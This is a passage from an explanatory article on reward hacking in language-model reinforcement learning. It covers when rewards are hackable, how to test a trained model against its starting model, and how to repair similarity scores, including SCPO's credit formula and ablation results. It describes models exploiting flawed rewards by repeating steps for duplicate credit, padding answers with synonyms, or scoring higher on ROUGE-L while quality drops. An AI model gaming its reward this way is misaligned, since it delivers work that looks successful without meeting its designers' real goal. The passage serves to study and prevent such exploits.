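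A limit on KL divergence does not avoid this result by itself, because even a strict limit leaves a small region around the starting model in which all the probabilities can vary. A real network might avoid it, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can't adjust every probability independently. For restricted sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable reward and one that does not. They also prove that unhackable rewards always exist for a finite set of different policies, such as the checkpoints of one run, but a designer can't know those policies in advance.

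A hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, and training may never reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable reward too restrictive. It says a better definition should exclude rewards unrelated to the true objective and specify how low true performance must fall to count as hacking.

A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hacking to two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. If the reference is the starting model, designers can test for hacking by checking whether training raised the reward and lowered true quality. The result depends on how they measure quality. When Li and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on ROUGE-L, GPT-4 rated the answers lower than before, which would count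 as hacking, but human raters rated them slightly higher, which would not.

### Repairing the similarity score

A designer can sometimes correct a mistake in the similarity score instead of adding a term to the reward. In the emotion-recognition project, Lian and colleagues penalized long lists because their score removed synonyms before computing precision. They could instead have counted each synonym as an extra prediction, which would reduce the reward for duplicates without a separate length penalty. If a model listed two words for each of three correct emotions, precision would fall from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67.

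*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into the similarity score from the start. Its method, SCPO, trains agents on long tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house. An agent that fails near the end may have taken many correct steps, but a reward based only on the result treats every step as a failure. SCPO therefore compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a successful attempt at the same task.

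A frozen language model gives each pair of steps a similarity M between 0 and 1. A failed step earns credit only if M exceeds a threshold and the matching step lies beyond every reference step that has already earned credit. The amount is:

```
credit = max(0, M − λ) / (1 − λ)
```

Here λ is a baseline similarity that earns no reward. With λ = 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.75. If the agent opens the same drawer five times, only one of those steps can earn credit for matching "open the drawer" in the successful attempt. BLEU limits credit for repeated n-grams in the same way.

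Xu and colleagues tested the rule against repeated credit by removing it and changing nothing else. Average success over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 93.7% to 90.1%, but the runs varied by several points, so the overall difference is uncertain. Success fell more on tasks that involve placing two objects, from 90.9% to 77.8%, and rose on the simplest tasks, from 96.0% to 100%. Even without the rule, the agents did better than the 86.7% published for the underlying method without any similarity credit, so the harm from repeated credit did not make the similarity term useless.

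A repair like this adds no new score for the policy to exploit and no extra weight to tune, but it corrects only the double counting. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a step can resemble a successful one and still be irrelevant or harmful. They saw no clear improvement on mathematics or code, where a small difference in wording can make a step wrong. The method also does nothing when every attempt in a group fails.

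Repairs also require designers to anticipate the exploit, as SCPO's designers did when they expected agents to repeat themselves. A second score can block an exploit that nobody has foreseen, but only if it doesn't overrate the same text. Yan and colleagues did not need a rule against hotel reviews, because BERTScore gave the sentence a low score.
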